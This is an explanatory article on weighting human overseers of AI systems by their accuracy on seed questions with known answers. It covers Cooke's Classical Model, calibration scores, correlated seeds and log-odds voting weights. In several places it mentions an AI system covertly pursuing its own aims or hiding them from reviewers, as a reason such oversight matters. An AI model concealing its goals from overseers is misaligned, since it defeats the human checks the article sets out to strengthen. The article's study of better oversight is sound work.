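# Weighting Human Overseers by Their Record on Checkable Questions

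## The proposal and the terms it needs

Performance weighting combines several people's judgments, weighting each person's by their record on questions with known answers. Risk analysts have used it since the 1980s, mostly in the form of Roger Cooke's Classical Model, which was first set out in publications from 1987 to 1991 (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2019). Engineers have used it to estimate the chance that dikes along the Dutch Rhine will fail (TU Delft, *Introduction to expert judgment*). The same method could apply to overseers of AI, meaning people whose judgments of an AI system's output are used to train, approve or correct that system.

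Suppose an AI system writes a forty-page argument that its successor is safe to release. Of the five people who review it, three think it is sound and two think it has a fatal gap, and nobody can look up who is right. All five have also reviewed the same thirty older arguments, and the organisers know which of those were sound. One of the two dissenters caught nearly all the flawed ones, while two of the three who approved the new argument missed half of them.

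The panel's conclusion can depend on how much each of the five opinions counts. Suppose the reviewers put the probability that the new argument is sound at 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. Equal weighting gives each reviewer a weight of one fifth, so the average is 0.58. Performance weighting bases each reviewer's weight on their record on the thirty old arguments. If those weights were 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.30 and 0.40, the average would be 0.40. The panel would then lean against the argument, even though no reviewer had changed position or learned anything new about it.

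That shift makes sense only if people who judged the old arguments well will also judge the new one well. The extent to which they do is called transfer. Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, count it among the method's main assumptions. Equal weighting discards useful information about who is likely to be right when transfer is strong, but if transfer is weak, performance weighting lets people who are good at something else make the decision.

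The five reviewers are invented, but researchers at the UK AI Security Institute expect a similar problem. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) examines a plan under which AI agents take over more and more of the research into whether AI systems are safe, while people judge the agents' work. The end product is an estimate of the probability that the next system is not covertly pursuing its own aims, and somebody has to decide whether to believe that estimate.

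### Seed questions and target questions

The thirty old arguments are seed questions, which means the organisers know the true answers, or will soon learn them, and the people answering do not. The new argument is a target question, which means somebody wants the answer but nobody can check it when the judgment is needed. Risk analysts also call seed questions "calibration questions" and target questions "questions of interest". Firms that pay people to label data call their seed questions "gold items" and mix them unmarked into the ordinary work.

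*Anticipated impacts of Brexit scenarios on UK food prices* (2019) provides a simple example of the pairing. The targets were future price changes, which the researchers wanted experts to estimate. The facilitator wrote the seeds as questions about past price changes, and only the analysts had the answers.

Seeds differ in how closely they relate to the target. Hanea and Nane prefer questions from the same subject whose answers will appear shortly after the experts reply, such as a figure in a forthcoming official report. Questions about the past risk testing memory, and questions about the past in a neighbouring subject are the last resort. Sometimes only neighbouring subjects are available. Hanea and Nane describe a panel that had to estimate the effects of a parasite on an oyster species it had only recently begun to infect. No data existed on that pairing, so the seeds concerned the same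 parasite in another oyster and a related parasite in the same oyster. Overseers of a new kind of AI system may often be in the same position.

Organisers can also make seeds. In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Jan Leike proposed taking a real answer to a real request and deliberately altering it to test whether evaluators can detect the change. The task stays realistic, and the organisers know what they changed.

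### Calibration and accuracy

A reviewer can give only a verdict, or a probability that the verdict is right. To estimate a quantity, such as the number of times a system will break a rule in 1,000 trials, a reviewer usually gives a set of quantiles. A quantile is a value below which the person places a stated share of the probability. Experts in the Classical Model normally give the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles. A reviewer who answers 4, 20 and 90 thinks there is a 5% chance that the true number is below 4, a 50% chance that it is below 20, and a 5% chance that it is above 90.

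Such an answer can be judged on its accuracy and its calibration. Accuracy is how close the best estimate, here 20, is to the truth. Calibration is how well the probabilities a person states match how often things turn out that way. Over twenty quantities, a well-calibrated reviewer's ranges from the 5th to the 95th percentile should contain about eighteen of the true values. A reviewer whose ranges contain only eleven is overconfident, even if every best estimate was fairly close. A reviewer whose best estimates miss by a wide margin each time can still be well calibrated if the ranges are wide enough to allow for it.

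The Classical Model scores calibration but not accuracy, partly because seed questions come in different units and an average error across tonnes, percentages and years means little. Its calibration score is confusingly called statistical accuracy. The score is a p-value, the probability of a mismatch at least as large as the observed one if the true values fell inside the expert's ranges as often as the expert said they would.

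A reviewer's answers can be perfectly calibrated without helping anyone tell a good argument from a bad one. If 60% of a set of arguments are sound, for example, a reviewer who answers "60%" to every one is perfectly calibrated. For quantities, the Classical Model therefore adds a second score, informativeness, which measures how narrow an expert's ranges are compared with a flat distribution that treats every value as equally likely.

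### Pooling the judgments and testing the pool

The result of combining a panel's answers is the pooled judgment. With probabilities p₁ to pₙ and weights w₁ to wₙ that add up to one, it is

pooled judgment = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ.

Equal weighting sets every weight w to 1/n. Cooke calls the pooled judgment the "decision maker", an unfortunate name because it refers to a calculated distribution, not the person who has to decide. Analysts can score the pooled judgment on the seed questions as if it were another expert.

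If the same seeds both set the weights and test them, the test is in-sample and favors weights chosen to fit those questions. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) raises this objection to an early comparison by Cooke and Goossens, since a good score there may not carry over to quantities outside the seed set. An out-of-sample test uses questions that played no part in setting the weights. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) runs such a test in simulation, using twenty seeds to weight eight simulated experts and forty new questions to test the outcome.

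In real panels, the fresh questions are usually more seeds, because seeds have known answers. A test of this kind can show that a good record predicts good answers to further checkable questions. Direct evidence on whether it also predicts good answers to the targets has to come from targets whose answers later became known.

### Discrimination

Much oversight ends in a yes or a no, and there a simpler measure will do. Discrimination is the rate at which an overseer accepts correct outputs minus the rate at which the overseer accepts wrong ones. Take an overseer who reviews 100 outputs, 80 of them correct:

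| | Output is correct | Output is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Overseer accepts | 56 | 2 |
| Overseer rejects | 24 | 18 |
| Total | 80 | 20 |

This overseer accepts 70% of the correct outputs and 10% of the wrong ones, so their discrimination is 0.70 − 0.10 = 0.60. Discrimination is 1 for an overseer who sorts perfectly, 0 for one who accepts correct and wrong outputs at the same rate, and −1 for one who rejects every correct output and accepts every wrong one.

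The overseer in the table gives the right verdict 74 times out of 100. A colleague who accepts everything without reading it is right 80 times but has a discrimination of zero. A plain count of right verdicts overrates people who accept everything, and it does so more as the AI system improves. One of the experiments with human judges in *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) used questions that the model answered correctly 75% of the time, so anyone who simply deferred to it could expect to score 75%. Measuring discrimination removes this advantage, but it treats the two kinds of error as equally bad, which is wrong wherever a false acceptance does more harm than a false rejection.

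### What overseers do now

The most common job is probably comparing answers. A person reads two or more replies from a model and picks the better one, and developers train the model on these choices. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 calls this work "preference selection" and lists it alongside safety evaluation and adversarial testing, in which workers try to provoke bad behaviour. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, roughly 50,000 people used Anthropic's human feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026 and generated about 133 million exchanges.

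OpenAI, too, relies on thousands of contractors. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, reports that several lost their jobs for using an AI to do the work. This matters for any weighting scheme, because a record is evidence about a person only if that person did the judging.

Other overseers grade an output against a rubric, a written list of what a good output must contain, or check its factual claims one at a time. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) study people who fact-check with an AI assistant.

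Agents are systems that carry out a task over many steps, so reviewing their work takes longer. For *OSReward* (2026), a project on judging agents that operate computers, three annotators independently replayed each run step by step, chose a verdict and wrote down their reasons. More experienced reviewers handled disagreements. This took about 800 hours in total. Security engineers do a related job when they review software patches that a model suggests.

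In debate, two copies of a model argue for opposite answers and a person judges which is right. Researchers hope that a judge who knows less than the models can still pick out the truthful side. So far, debate is mainly a research method.

The same overseer can encounter a checkable item and an uncheckable one within ten minutes, so the type of job does not determine whether anyone can check the result.

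| Task | Checkable at once | Checkable later | Never checkable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing answers | Which reply solves the equation | Which reply forecasts the election correctly | Which poem is better |
| Grading against a rubric | Whether the summary gives the date | Whether the recommended plan works | Whether the tone is tactful |
| Reviewing an agent's work | Whether the code passes its tests | Whether the patch holds up in use | Whether the agent showed good taste |
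| Judging a debate | A question with an answer key | A question about next year's prices | A question of values |

### Three reasons why nobody can check

People who write about AI often divide tasks into easy-to-verify and hard-to-verify ones. The forum post *9 kinds of hard to verify tasks* likens this to dividing birds into ravens and non-ravens. For weighting overseers, it is useful to distinguish three kinds of uncheckable judgment, because the organiser has a different supply of seeds for each.

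**Late answers.** The answers to some questions arrive only after the decision has been made. Wei points out in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that anyone can propose a new diet in a sentence, but finding out whether it benefits the general population would take years. Whether an AI system will behave well once released is also a late question, and a riskier one, because the way to find out is to release it. Bowkis and colleagues stress that an over-optimistic safety assessment could lead to a dangerous system being used before anyone notices the mistake. Late questions do eventually supply seeds, because those asked three years ago may have answers today, but a record earned on the systems of that time may have little relevance to current ones.

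**Costly checks.** In these cases the answer can be found, but nobody will spend what it takes to check every item. Wei's example is an essay that takes longer to fact-check than to write. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, note that human evaluation grows more expensive as a model's reasoning gets longer and its tasks take more steps. Expertise can also be scarce. Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, consider problems that span too many fields for any one person to verify the answer. For example, a cardiologist may be able to rule out heart disease but not name the illness.

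Performance weighting is most promising for questions that are expensive to check. An organiser who cannot afford to check 10,000 outputs may be able to check 100 of them, drawn at random, as thoroughly as the budget allows. Those 100 become seeds of exactly the same kind as the targets, so the organiser has to assume very little to expect that performance on the seeds will carry over to the targets.

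The forum post *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* makes much the same distinction between oversight that fails because its labels arrive too late and oversight that fails because the budget covers too few of them.

Some questions can't be settled with any amount of time or money, because people don't agree on what would make an answer right. Yang and colleagues give the example of creative writing, where several outcomes may be valid, depending on context and preference. Seed questions of the same kind can't have true answers either. The organiser has to take seeds from a related kind of question that does have true answers, or use the opinions of respected judges as the answers. In the second case, an overseer's record measures agreement with those judges.

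This third kind is narrower than it may look. Bowkis and colleagues call a task "fuzzy" when it lacks clear evaluation criteria and reasonable experts may disagree about it, but many fuzzy tasks still have a correct answer. Deciding whether a photograph shows a bus is fuzzy in their sense, yet hardly anyone gets it wrong. There is also a fact about whether a system is hiding its aims, even if people judge it badly.

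The argument in front of the five reviewers contains several kinds of judgment. Whether the twelfth experiment would give the same result again is a costly question, because answering it means rerunning the experiment. Whether the successor misbehaves after release is a late question, because nobody can check the answer before then. There may be no agreed answer to how much risk still counts as "safe", so two reviewers with flawless records could disagree about it indefinitely.

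## How the Classical Model turns answers into weights

The Classical Model normally works on quantities, so analysts cannot apply it directly to the five reviewers' verdicts on whether an argument is sound. Weighting reviewers on yes-or-no verdicts requires a version Cooke proposed for events that either happen or don't, in which experts sort each event into a probability bin such as 10% or 20%. Hanea and Nane note that this version has rarely been used and needs many more seed questions to give reliable scores.

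Suppose instead that the reviewers must estimate how many times a new AI system will break a rule in 1,000 trials. The organisers already have the counts for ten older systems, but the reviewers have not seen those counts. These ten counts are the seeds. For each seed, a reviewer states a 5th, a 50th and a 95th percentile, as for the new system.

### Scoring statistical accuracy

The three percentiles divide the possible values into four bins. If a reviewer's percentiles are right, then over many questions 5% of the true values will fall in the lowest bin, 45% in each of the two middle bins and 5% in the highest. The analyst counts where the true values actually fell. With N seeds, and with s₁ to s₄ for the shares of true values in the four bins, the analyst computes

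T = 2N · [s₁ ln(s₁/0.05) + s₂ ln(s₂/0.45) + s₃ ln(s₃/0.45) + s₄ ln(s₄/0.05)].

An empty bin adds nothing to the sum. T is zero when the shares match the stated probabilities exactly, and it grows as the two diverge. If the reviewer's probabilities were right and the seeds were independent, T would roughly follow a chi-squared distribution with 3 degrees of freedom. Statistical accuracy is the probability that this distribution produces a value at least as large as T. The model is called "classical" because it borrows this method from classical hypothesis testing, as Cooke and Goossens explain in *TU Delft expert judgment data base* (2008).

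Here are two invented experts with ten seeds each:

| | Below 5th | 5th to 50th | 50th to 95th | Above 95th | T | Statistical accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected | 0.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 | | |
| Expert A | 1 | 4 | 5 | 0 | 1.5 | 0.68 |
| Expert B | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 15.0 | 0.002 |

For A, the sum in the brackets is 0.069 − 0.047 + 0.053 + 0 = 0.075, and multiplying by 20 gives 1.5. For B, it is 0.538 − 0.162 − 0.162 + 0.538 = 0.751, which gives 15.0. Expert B expected about one in ten true values to fall outside the stated ranges, but six in ten did.

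Experts also lose points for ranges that are too wide. An expert whose 90% ranges catch all ten true values, five on each side of the median, scores 0.55. With twenty seed questions, catching every value in the same even split scores only 0.24, because 90% ranges should miss about two of twenty.

The score ignores how far off a best estimate was, which can produce odd results. Hanea and Nane describe two experts who gave identical ranges for ten seeds and differed only in four medians. The expert whose four medians were exactly right scored 0.39, while the other scored 0.83. This happened because a true value equal to the median counts as falling in the bin below it, which left the first expert with lopsided bin counts of 1, 6, 2 and 1. The highest possible score with ten seeds is 0.83, because a perfect match would require fractional bin counts, and a score of 1 requires at least twenty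 seeds.

### Informativeness and the weight

Informativeness needs a background range for each question. The analyst takes the smallest interval that covers every expert's percentiles and the true value, if known, and extends it at each end by 10% of its length. The analyst then spreads each expert's probability evenly within each bin. If r₁ to r₄ are the shares of the background range that the four bins take up, and p₁ to p₄ are the probabilities 0.05, 0.45, 0.45 and 0.05, the expert's informativeness on that question is

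I = p₁ ln(p₁/r₁) + p₂ ln(p₂/r₂) + p₃ ln(p₃/r₃) + p₄ ln(p₄/r₄).

An expert's overall informativeness is the average of their informativeness on each seed question. When the answers to a question span about four orders of magnitude or more, analysts usually work on a logarithmic scale.

On a background range from 0 to 100, percentiles of 30, 50 and 70 score 0.55, and the narrower 40, 50 and 60 score 1.14. Hanea and Nane point out that the much wider 15, 17 and 75 score 1.15, because the expert put nearly half the probability between 15 and 17. An expert's informativeness also depends on who else is on the panel, since everyone's percentiles help set the background range.

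The weight is the product of the two scores, unless statistical accuracy falls below a cut-off α:

weight ∝ statistical accuracy × informativeness, if statistical accuracy ≥ α; otherwise 0.

If B is twice as informative as A, and the cut-off is ignored for now, the products are in the ratio 0.68 to 0.0036 and A gets 99.5% of the weight. B would have to be almost 380 times as informative as A to get equal weight. Among 322 experts in panels run before 2006, Hanea and Nane found informativeness scores between 0.25 and 3.81, so the most informative expert scored only about 15 times as high as the least.

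These are global weights, which give an expert the same weight on every question. Analysts can also compute item weights, which use the expert's informativeness on each question instead of the average. An expert who feels unsure about one target can then give a wider range and lose influence on that target alone. This works only if experts know which questions they know little about, and Cooke and Goossens have anecdotal evidence that it works better as experts get more training in stating probabilities. Hanea and Nane compared the two kinds of weights in 74 professional panels, scoring the pools on the same seeds that had set the weights, and the pool with item weights had the higher product of accuracy and informativeness in 41% of the panels.

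### Where the cut-off comes from

To choose α, the analyst tries each expert's statistical accuracy in turn as the cut-off. The lowest value keeps every expert, and the highest keeps only the best-calibrated expert or experts. The analyst scores the pooled judgment from each cut-off on the seeds, then chooses the cut-off with the highest product of statistical accuracy and informativeness.

The winning pool is often very small. In 15 of the 45 panels that Cooke and Goossens reviewed, a single expert received all the weight. The same happened among the eleven fisheries experts in *Supplementary Online Material Structured Expert Judgment for Asian Carp with Out-of-Sample Validation*. Their statistical accuracy ranged from 0.000002 to 0.76, and the expert with 0.76 received all the weight. Two others were more informative, so their products of statistical accuracy and informativeness were slightly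 higher, at 0.68 and 0.67 against 0.65. But the cut-off applies only to statistical accuracy, so any pool that included either of them also had to include the most accurate expert, and every larger pool scored worse on the seed questions.

Experts with zero weight still affect the result through the background ranges. Hanea and Nane describe a panel on ice sheets in which removing one zero-weight expert altogether cut the pool's statistical accuracy from 0.7 to 0.3.

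The reason for the cut-off has to do with incentives, since a scoring rule can reward experts for misstating their beliefs. Cooke and Goossens (1999), in *Procedures Guide for Structured Expert Judgment*, illustrate this with a simple rule under which an expert's score is the probability they gave to whatever happened. An expert who believes three outcomes have probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% gets an expected score of 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38 by reporting them honestly. Claiming to be certain of the first outcome raises the expected score to 0.50, so the expert does better by exaggerating. A scoring rule is strictly proper if experts get their highest expected score only by stating what they believe.

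The Classical Model rewards informative ranges, which tempts experts to report narrower ranges than they believe in. Experts who report honestly expect the true values to land in the four bins at the stated rates, so with many seed questions their calibration score is about equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and it clears a cut-off of 0.05 about 95% of the time. Experts who narrow their ranges expect too many misses. As the seed questions accumulate, their score sinks towards zero and eventually falls below any fixed cut-off, after which they get no weight, however informative their ranges are. Cooke therefore calls the rule "asymptotically" strictly proper.

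The argument requires a positive cut-off but doesn't determine its value, so analysts are free to pick the one that gives the best pool. The argument also holds only in the long run, and ten or twenty seeds are too few for that. Yuri Calleo's *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* reports simulations with 30 independent seeds. Experts whose ranges were 80% of the correct width scored below 0.05 only 23% of the time, so those who mildly exaggerate their certainty will usually go unpunished. The figure rose to 65% for ranges 65% of the correct width.

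Cooke and Goossens tried searching for whatever weights gave the best-scoring pool, ignoring incentives, and found that the weights did not generally reflect how well individual experts had done. In a panel on Dutch office rents, three portfolio managers had statistical accuracy of 0.33, 0.15 and 0.02. A pool of the first and third would have scored better than the first alone or a pool of the first and second, so an unrestricted search would have given weight to the third manager and none to the second, even though the second had the better record. Experts would find that hard to accept, and the cut-off prevents it.

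### A steep score

An expert's statistical accuracy can fall sharply after a few surprises. Cooke and Goossens's guide says this often puzzles scientists at first, and illustrates it with a coin that lands heads six times in ten. If an expert put the chance of heads at one half, the probability of six or more heads under that estimate is 0.38. If the expert said one tenth, it is about 0.0001. With twenty seeds and five experts, statistical accuracy typically varies across the panel by a factor of 10,000, while informativeness seldom varies by more than a factor of three.

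This steepness gives the method much of its value. Overconfident people give narrow ranges, so if informativeness counted for more, the panel would follow whoever sounded surest. Instead, narrow ranges can't make up for a bad record. The method can also pick out one or two good experts from a large and mostly poor panel, where equal weighting would give them little influence.

But much of an expert's weight can depend on very little evidence. Suppose some of expert B's six misses had fallen just inside the stated ranges. In the table, B is still twice as informative as A, and the cut-off is ignored.

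| B's bins | Statistical accuracy | B's share of the weight |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0.002 | 0.5% |
| 2, 3, 2, 3 | 0.014 | 4% |
| 2, 3, 3, 2 | 0.10 | 23% |
| 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.83 | 71% |

Two near misses would have raised B's influence more than fortyfold. The guide describes a smaller effect for typical panels, where removing one of twenty seeds may change an expert's score by a factor of two. It tells analysts to always check how the results change when they drop seeds one at a time.

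Hanea and Nane advise reading the calibration scores as rough levels. In their view, 0.83 and 0.39 both indicate good calibration, and the difference means little, partly because the chi-squared distribution is a poor approximation with only ten seed questions. This is sensible advice, but the weighting formula uses the exact scores, so an expert who scores 0.83 gets more than twice the weight of an equally informative expert who scores 0.39.

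Weights are also relative, so a high weight can go to a bad expert. In a panel on political violence that Calleo reanalysed, all 15 experts who had answered every seed scored below 0.001 on statistical accuracy, and one of them still received 98% of the weight. An organiser who saw only the weights would think this expert was good, so the organiser has to look at statistical accuracy as well.

### Choosing the seeds

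Cooke originally recommended eight to ten seeds for quantities, and the 1999 guide gives 10 to 30 as typical. Hanea and Nane now recommend at least 15 for a workshop of a day or more with up to 35 targets, though they say this is based on experience, not research on experts' fatigue. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (Williams, Wilson and Wilson, 2020) reports Bolger and Rowe's estimate that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration takes 1,546 judgments. This conflicts less with the recommendations than it seems to, because ten seeds are enough to distinguish A from B. They aren't enough to distinguish A from somebody slightly worse, which is a problem because the formula acts on both differences.

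The seeds should come from the experts' own field. The guide describes an experiment that compared teachers and students at a technical training institution. The teachers were significantly better calibrated and more informative on technical questions, but there was no significant difference on general knowledge, so an organiser who used general-knowledge seeds would have missed the teachers' advantage. The kind of question matters even within a field. Dutch weather forecasters, followed over six years, were much better calibrated on conditions up to 12 hours ahead than on later ones, so their record on the next few hours would have overstated their calibration for the following day.

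The fisheries panel's 15 seeds were field-specific questions, such as the biomass of walleye in Lake Erie in 2011, the percentage of fish in the diet of yearling white bass, and the kilograms of Asian carp caught in two stretches of a Chicago-area waterway in 2012. A good fisheries biologist won't know these numbers but can reason towards them. Hanea and Nane ask for a varied set of seeds that, like the target questions, makes experts combine several sources of uncertainty.

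They also insist that seeds take the same form as targets. In two studies, experts who were better at giving percentiles for single quantities tended to be worse at judging the dependence between quantities. This is a reason not to score AI overseers on one kind of task, such as estimating failure rates, and then use the weights on another, such as judging whether a safety argument holds.

Writing such seeds takes specialists. Hanea and Nane recommend consulting a couple of them and trying out the questions beforehand. Anyone who helps with the seeds cannot then sit on the panel, which is a real drawback in a small field.

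Cooke and Goossens argue that suitable seeds should exist wherever expert judgment makes sense. A question calls for experts only if there is relevant science, and relevant science provides measurements to ask about. For example, researchers don't poison people to measure how toxic a substance is to humans, but they have measurements on other species. Cooke and Goossens propose asking whether the people who commissioned the study would want someone with a terrible record on the seeds to have as much say on the targets as someone with an excellent one. If the seeds are too remote for the record to matter, they say the analyst should settle for another goal, such as surveying the range of expert opinion or giving each interested party an equal voice. So Cooke's principles don't support weighting overseers on seeds that nobody considers relevant to the target.

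### When the seeds share a cause

The chi-squared distribution in the scoring step assumes that the seeds are independent. Cooke and Goossens defend this assumption as a preference of the client, not a claim about the experts. An expert who saw the first few true values fall outside their ranges might widen the rest, and the client would rather have experts who don't need to learn from the exercise. This defense addresses dependence caused by learning, but seeds can also be linked by a common cause in the world.

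For example, the 16 seeds for the panel on office rents were the rent index for Amsterdam, Rotterdam, The Hague and Utrecht in each of four quarters. Only four of the 16 true values were above the medians of the equally weighted pool, whose statistical accuracy was a weak 0.056. Yet its medians were slightly closer to the true values than those of the performance-weighted pool. If Dutch office rents were generally lower than people had expected, the twelve low values look more like one surprise than twelve separate ones.

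The same could easily happen with the ten older AI systems. If they all came from one developer, and a change in its training methods made them all break the rule more often than anyone expected, the true answers could fall above a reviewer's range on most of the seeds. This could result from a single mistake by the reviewer, or from no mistake at all. Calleo shows that even an ideal expert, who uses all the available evidence correctly and states the right percentiles for each question, will have clustered misses when the seeds share a cause.

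If the seeds are independent, T behaves like the sum of three squared draws from a standard normal distribution. Calleo proves that when the seeds are dependent, T approaches a weighted sum of those squares, and that each weight is at least one if the dependence is positive. Positive dependence therefore tends to make T larger than expected under the chi-squared distribution, so well-calibrated experts look miscalibrated. Calleo calls the average of the three weights the design effect. Dividing the number of seeds by the design effect gives the effective number of seeds.

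The simplest correction replaces N in the formula for T with the effective number of seeds. If the design effect in the worked example were 2, the ten seeds would count as five and T would halve for both experts. A's statistical accuracy would rise from 0.68 to 0.86 and B's from 0.002 to 0.057. B, if twice as informative as A, would get 12% of the weight instead of 0.5%. Excalibur, the standard software for the Classical Model, has long had a "calibration power" setting that does this arithmetic, but nobody had given a statistical reason for choosing one value over another.

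Calleo simulated panels of perfectly calibrated experts and counted how often their statistical accuracy fell below 0.05. It should happen 5% of the time.

| Number of seeds | Independent | Strongly dependent | Most strongly dependent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.9% | 10.3% | 14.3% |
| 30 | 5.2% | 25.8% | 39.1% |
| 50 | 5.9% | 40.3% | 57.1% |
| 100 | 6.1% | 62.3% | 68.4% |

Adding seeds makes the problem worse, because the formula treats each one as independent evidence, although most repeat what the others have shown. In the worst case in the table, 100 seeds carry as much information as about 13 independent ones. If every pair of seeds has a correlation of at least ρ, the effective number of seeds stays below 3.684/ρ, however many the organiser adds. For a minimum correlation of 0.25, that limit is about 15. A company with thousands of logged answers from one AI model on one type of task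 may therefore have far less evidence about its overseers than the count suggests.

Calleo then estimated the dependence in three real panels, assuming that seeds were more closely related the more similar they were in region, period and type of quantity. In the panel on political violence, for instance, eight of the 21 seeds were the numbers of terrorist attacks in eight regions in the same year. Those 21 seeds carried as much information as about 11 independent ones. The 18 seeds in a panel on terrorism and conflict carried as much as about 13, and the 20 in a panel on oil and economic growth as much as about 11.

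These estimates are rough. Under other reasonable assumptions, the 21 seeds on political violence were equivalent to 8 to 15 independent ones. The main correction raised one terrorism panel expert's score from 0.015 to 0.079, but two alternatives raised it only to 0.043 and 0.017. The uncertainty arises because, when all the true values are higher than an expert expected, a single set of answers can't fully show whether the expert is biased or something unexpected raised them all together. Outside information can help, such as a long history of how the seed quantities have moved together.

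A better score does not necessarily produce better weights. In Calleo's out-of-sample test on simulated experts, with strongly dependent seeds and half the experts miscalibrated, the uncorrected weights cut the error by 17% compared with equal weighting, and the corrected ones by 14%. The uncorrected score penalised every expert too heavily, but it penalised the miscalibrated ones most. The cut-off mattered much more. Those figures come from pools without a cut-off. With the optimised cut-off, which concentrated the weight on one or two experts, the gains shrank to 4% and 2%.

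Dependence between seeds also distorts out-of-sample tests that split the seeds at random. If the seeds share a cause, the same unexpected event affects seeds in both parts, and experts who happened to be right about it do well in both. Calleo recommends keeping related seeds on the same side of the split.

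## When weights learned on known items should help: the statistics

The Classical Model scores ranges for quantities. For yes-or-no verdicts, such as whether a safety argument is sound, there is a simpler formula, which gives each person the weight

w = ln(p/(1 − p)),

where p is the probability that the person's verdict is right. Statisticians call this the log-odds weight, because p/(1 − p) is the odds that the person is right. The panel adds up the weights on each side and goes with the heavier side. Nitzan and Paroush published the result in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (1982). If the judges err independently and both answers are equally likely beforehand, no other way of using their verdicts is right more often.

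### Why the weights are log-odds

An overseer who is right 90% of the time is nine times as likely to call an argument sound when it is sound as when it is not. Their verdict of "sound" multiplies the odds that the argument is sound by nine. The same verdict from someone who is right 60% of the time multiplies the odds by 1.5. If the two err independently, their verdicts together multiply the odds by 13.5. Each overseer's weight is the logarithm of their multiplier, so weights can be added, and the side with the greater total is more probably right. An overseer who is right half the time gets a weight of zero, and one who is usually wrong gets a negative weight.

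Shapley and Grofman (1984), in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*, consider a panel of five with accuracies of 0.9, 0.9, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6. A simple majority would be right 87.7% of the time, less often than either of the best two alone. With log-odds weights, the panel would be right 92.7% of the time. Under these weights, the best two decide when they agree, and the weaker three improve accuracy by breaking the tie when they don't.

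The effect of a person's weight depends on who else is on the panel, even though the weight itself depends only on that person's accuracy. Very different sets of weights can also produce the same voting rule. Abramowitz, Lev and Mattei (2025) note in *Who Reviews The Reviewers?* that a panel of five has only seven distinct weighted majority rules. Many errors in the weights therefore leave the rule unchanged, though a small error can change it when the weights are near the boundary between two rules.

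The formula assumes that an overseer is equally good at recognizing correct and wrong outputs. The overseer used earlier to illustrate discrimination is better at recognizing wrong ones, accepting 70% of correct outputs and 10% of wrong ones. An acceptance from this person multiplies the odds that the output is correct by 7, adding ln 7 = 1.95 to the total. A rejection divides the odds by 3, subtracting ln 3 = 1.10. Since 80% of the outputs were correct, the total starts at ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 in favor of acceptance. If this overseer's rejection is the only vote, the total is 1.39 − 1.10 = 0.29, so the output still has a 57% chance of being correct. Shapley and Grofman handle unequal starting odds in the same way, by requiring more than a bare weighted majority for the less likely answer.

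### Five overseers

Suppose overseer A is right on 90% of the seed questions, and B, C, D and E are each right on 60%. A's weight is ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20, and each of the others gets ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41. Those four weights sum to 1.62, which is less than A's weight, so A decides every case alone.

If the scores carry over to the targets, the weighted panel is right 90% of the time. A simple majority needs three correct verdicts. When A is right, at least two of the other four must also be right, which happens 82.1% of the time. When A is wrong, at least three of the other four must be right, which happens 47.5% of the time. The majority is therefore right 0.9 × 0.821 + 0.1 × 0.475 = 79% of the time.

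Suppose A's skill does not carry over to the targets, and all five are right on 60% of them. The weighted panel still follows A, so it is right 60% of the time, while the majority is right 68% of the time. If only A's accuracy changes, the two rules are equally accurate when A is right on about 73% of the targets. A must therefore keep about 13 points of the 30-percentage-point lead on the seeds for weighting to match the majority.

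The others may also do better on the targets than on the seeds. If A is right 80% of the time and the others 70%, A is still the best overseer, yet the majority is right 86% of the time. This kind of change is likely when the test is short, because the highest scores are usually due partly to good luck and the lowest partly to bad luck.

### How few seeds mislead

Psychometricians, who study how well tests measure people, call the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people a test's reliability:

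reliability = variance of true accuracy / (variance of true accuracy + variance due to luck).

Suppose the overseers' true accuracies have a mean of 0.75 and a standard deviation of 0.05, which gives a variance of 0.0025. On a test of m independent items, luck adds a variance of about 0.185/m, which is 0.00925 for 20 items. The reliability is 0.0025/0.01175 = 0.21, so nearly four fifths of the variation in the scores is luck. Reaching a reliability of 0.8 takes about 300 items.

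Luck in the seed scores also weakens their link with the targets. The expected correlation between a person's seed score and their true accuracy on the targets is

transfer correlation × √reliability,

where the transfer correlation is the correlation between true accuracy on seeds and true accuracy on targets.

| Seeds | Reliability | Correlation with target skill, if transfer is 1 | If transfer is 0.5 |
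|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.21 | 0.46 | 0.23 |
| 100 | 0.57 | 0.76 | 0.38 |
| 300 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.45 |

With 20 seeds, the better of two randomly chosen overseers would score higher only about 65% of the time if transfer were perfect, and about 57% of the time if the transfer correlation were 0.5.

This makes transfer hard to measure. If the organisers later learn the answers to 20 targets and compare each overseer's two scores, luck will affect both, so even perfect transfer would produce an expected correlation of only 0.21. Researchers who found such a correlation between two short tests could easily conclude that skill hardly carries over, when the tests were too short. Forecasting tournaments provide evidence that skill persists from one batch of questions to the next, but that evidence also depends on how many questions each person answered.

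All these figures depend on how much the overseers' true accuracies differ. If those accuracies had a standard deviation of 0.15 instead of 0.05, the same 20 seeds would have a reliability of 0.73. Organisers can try to estimate the spread from the scores, but 20 seeds give a poor estimate of that too. If all the overseers were equally accurate, chance alone would give their scores a standard deviation of about 0.097. A true standard deviation of 0.05 would raise that only to 0.108.

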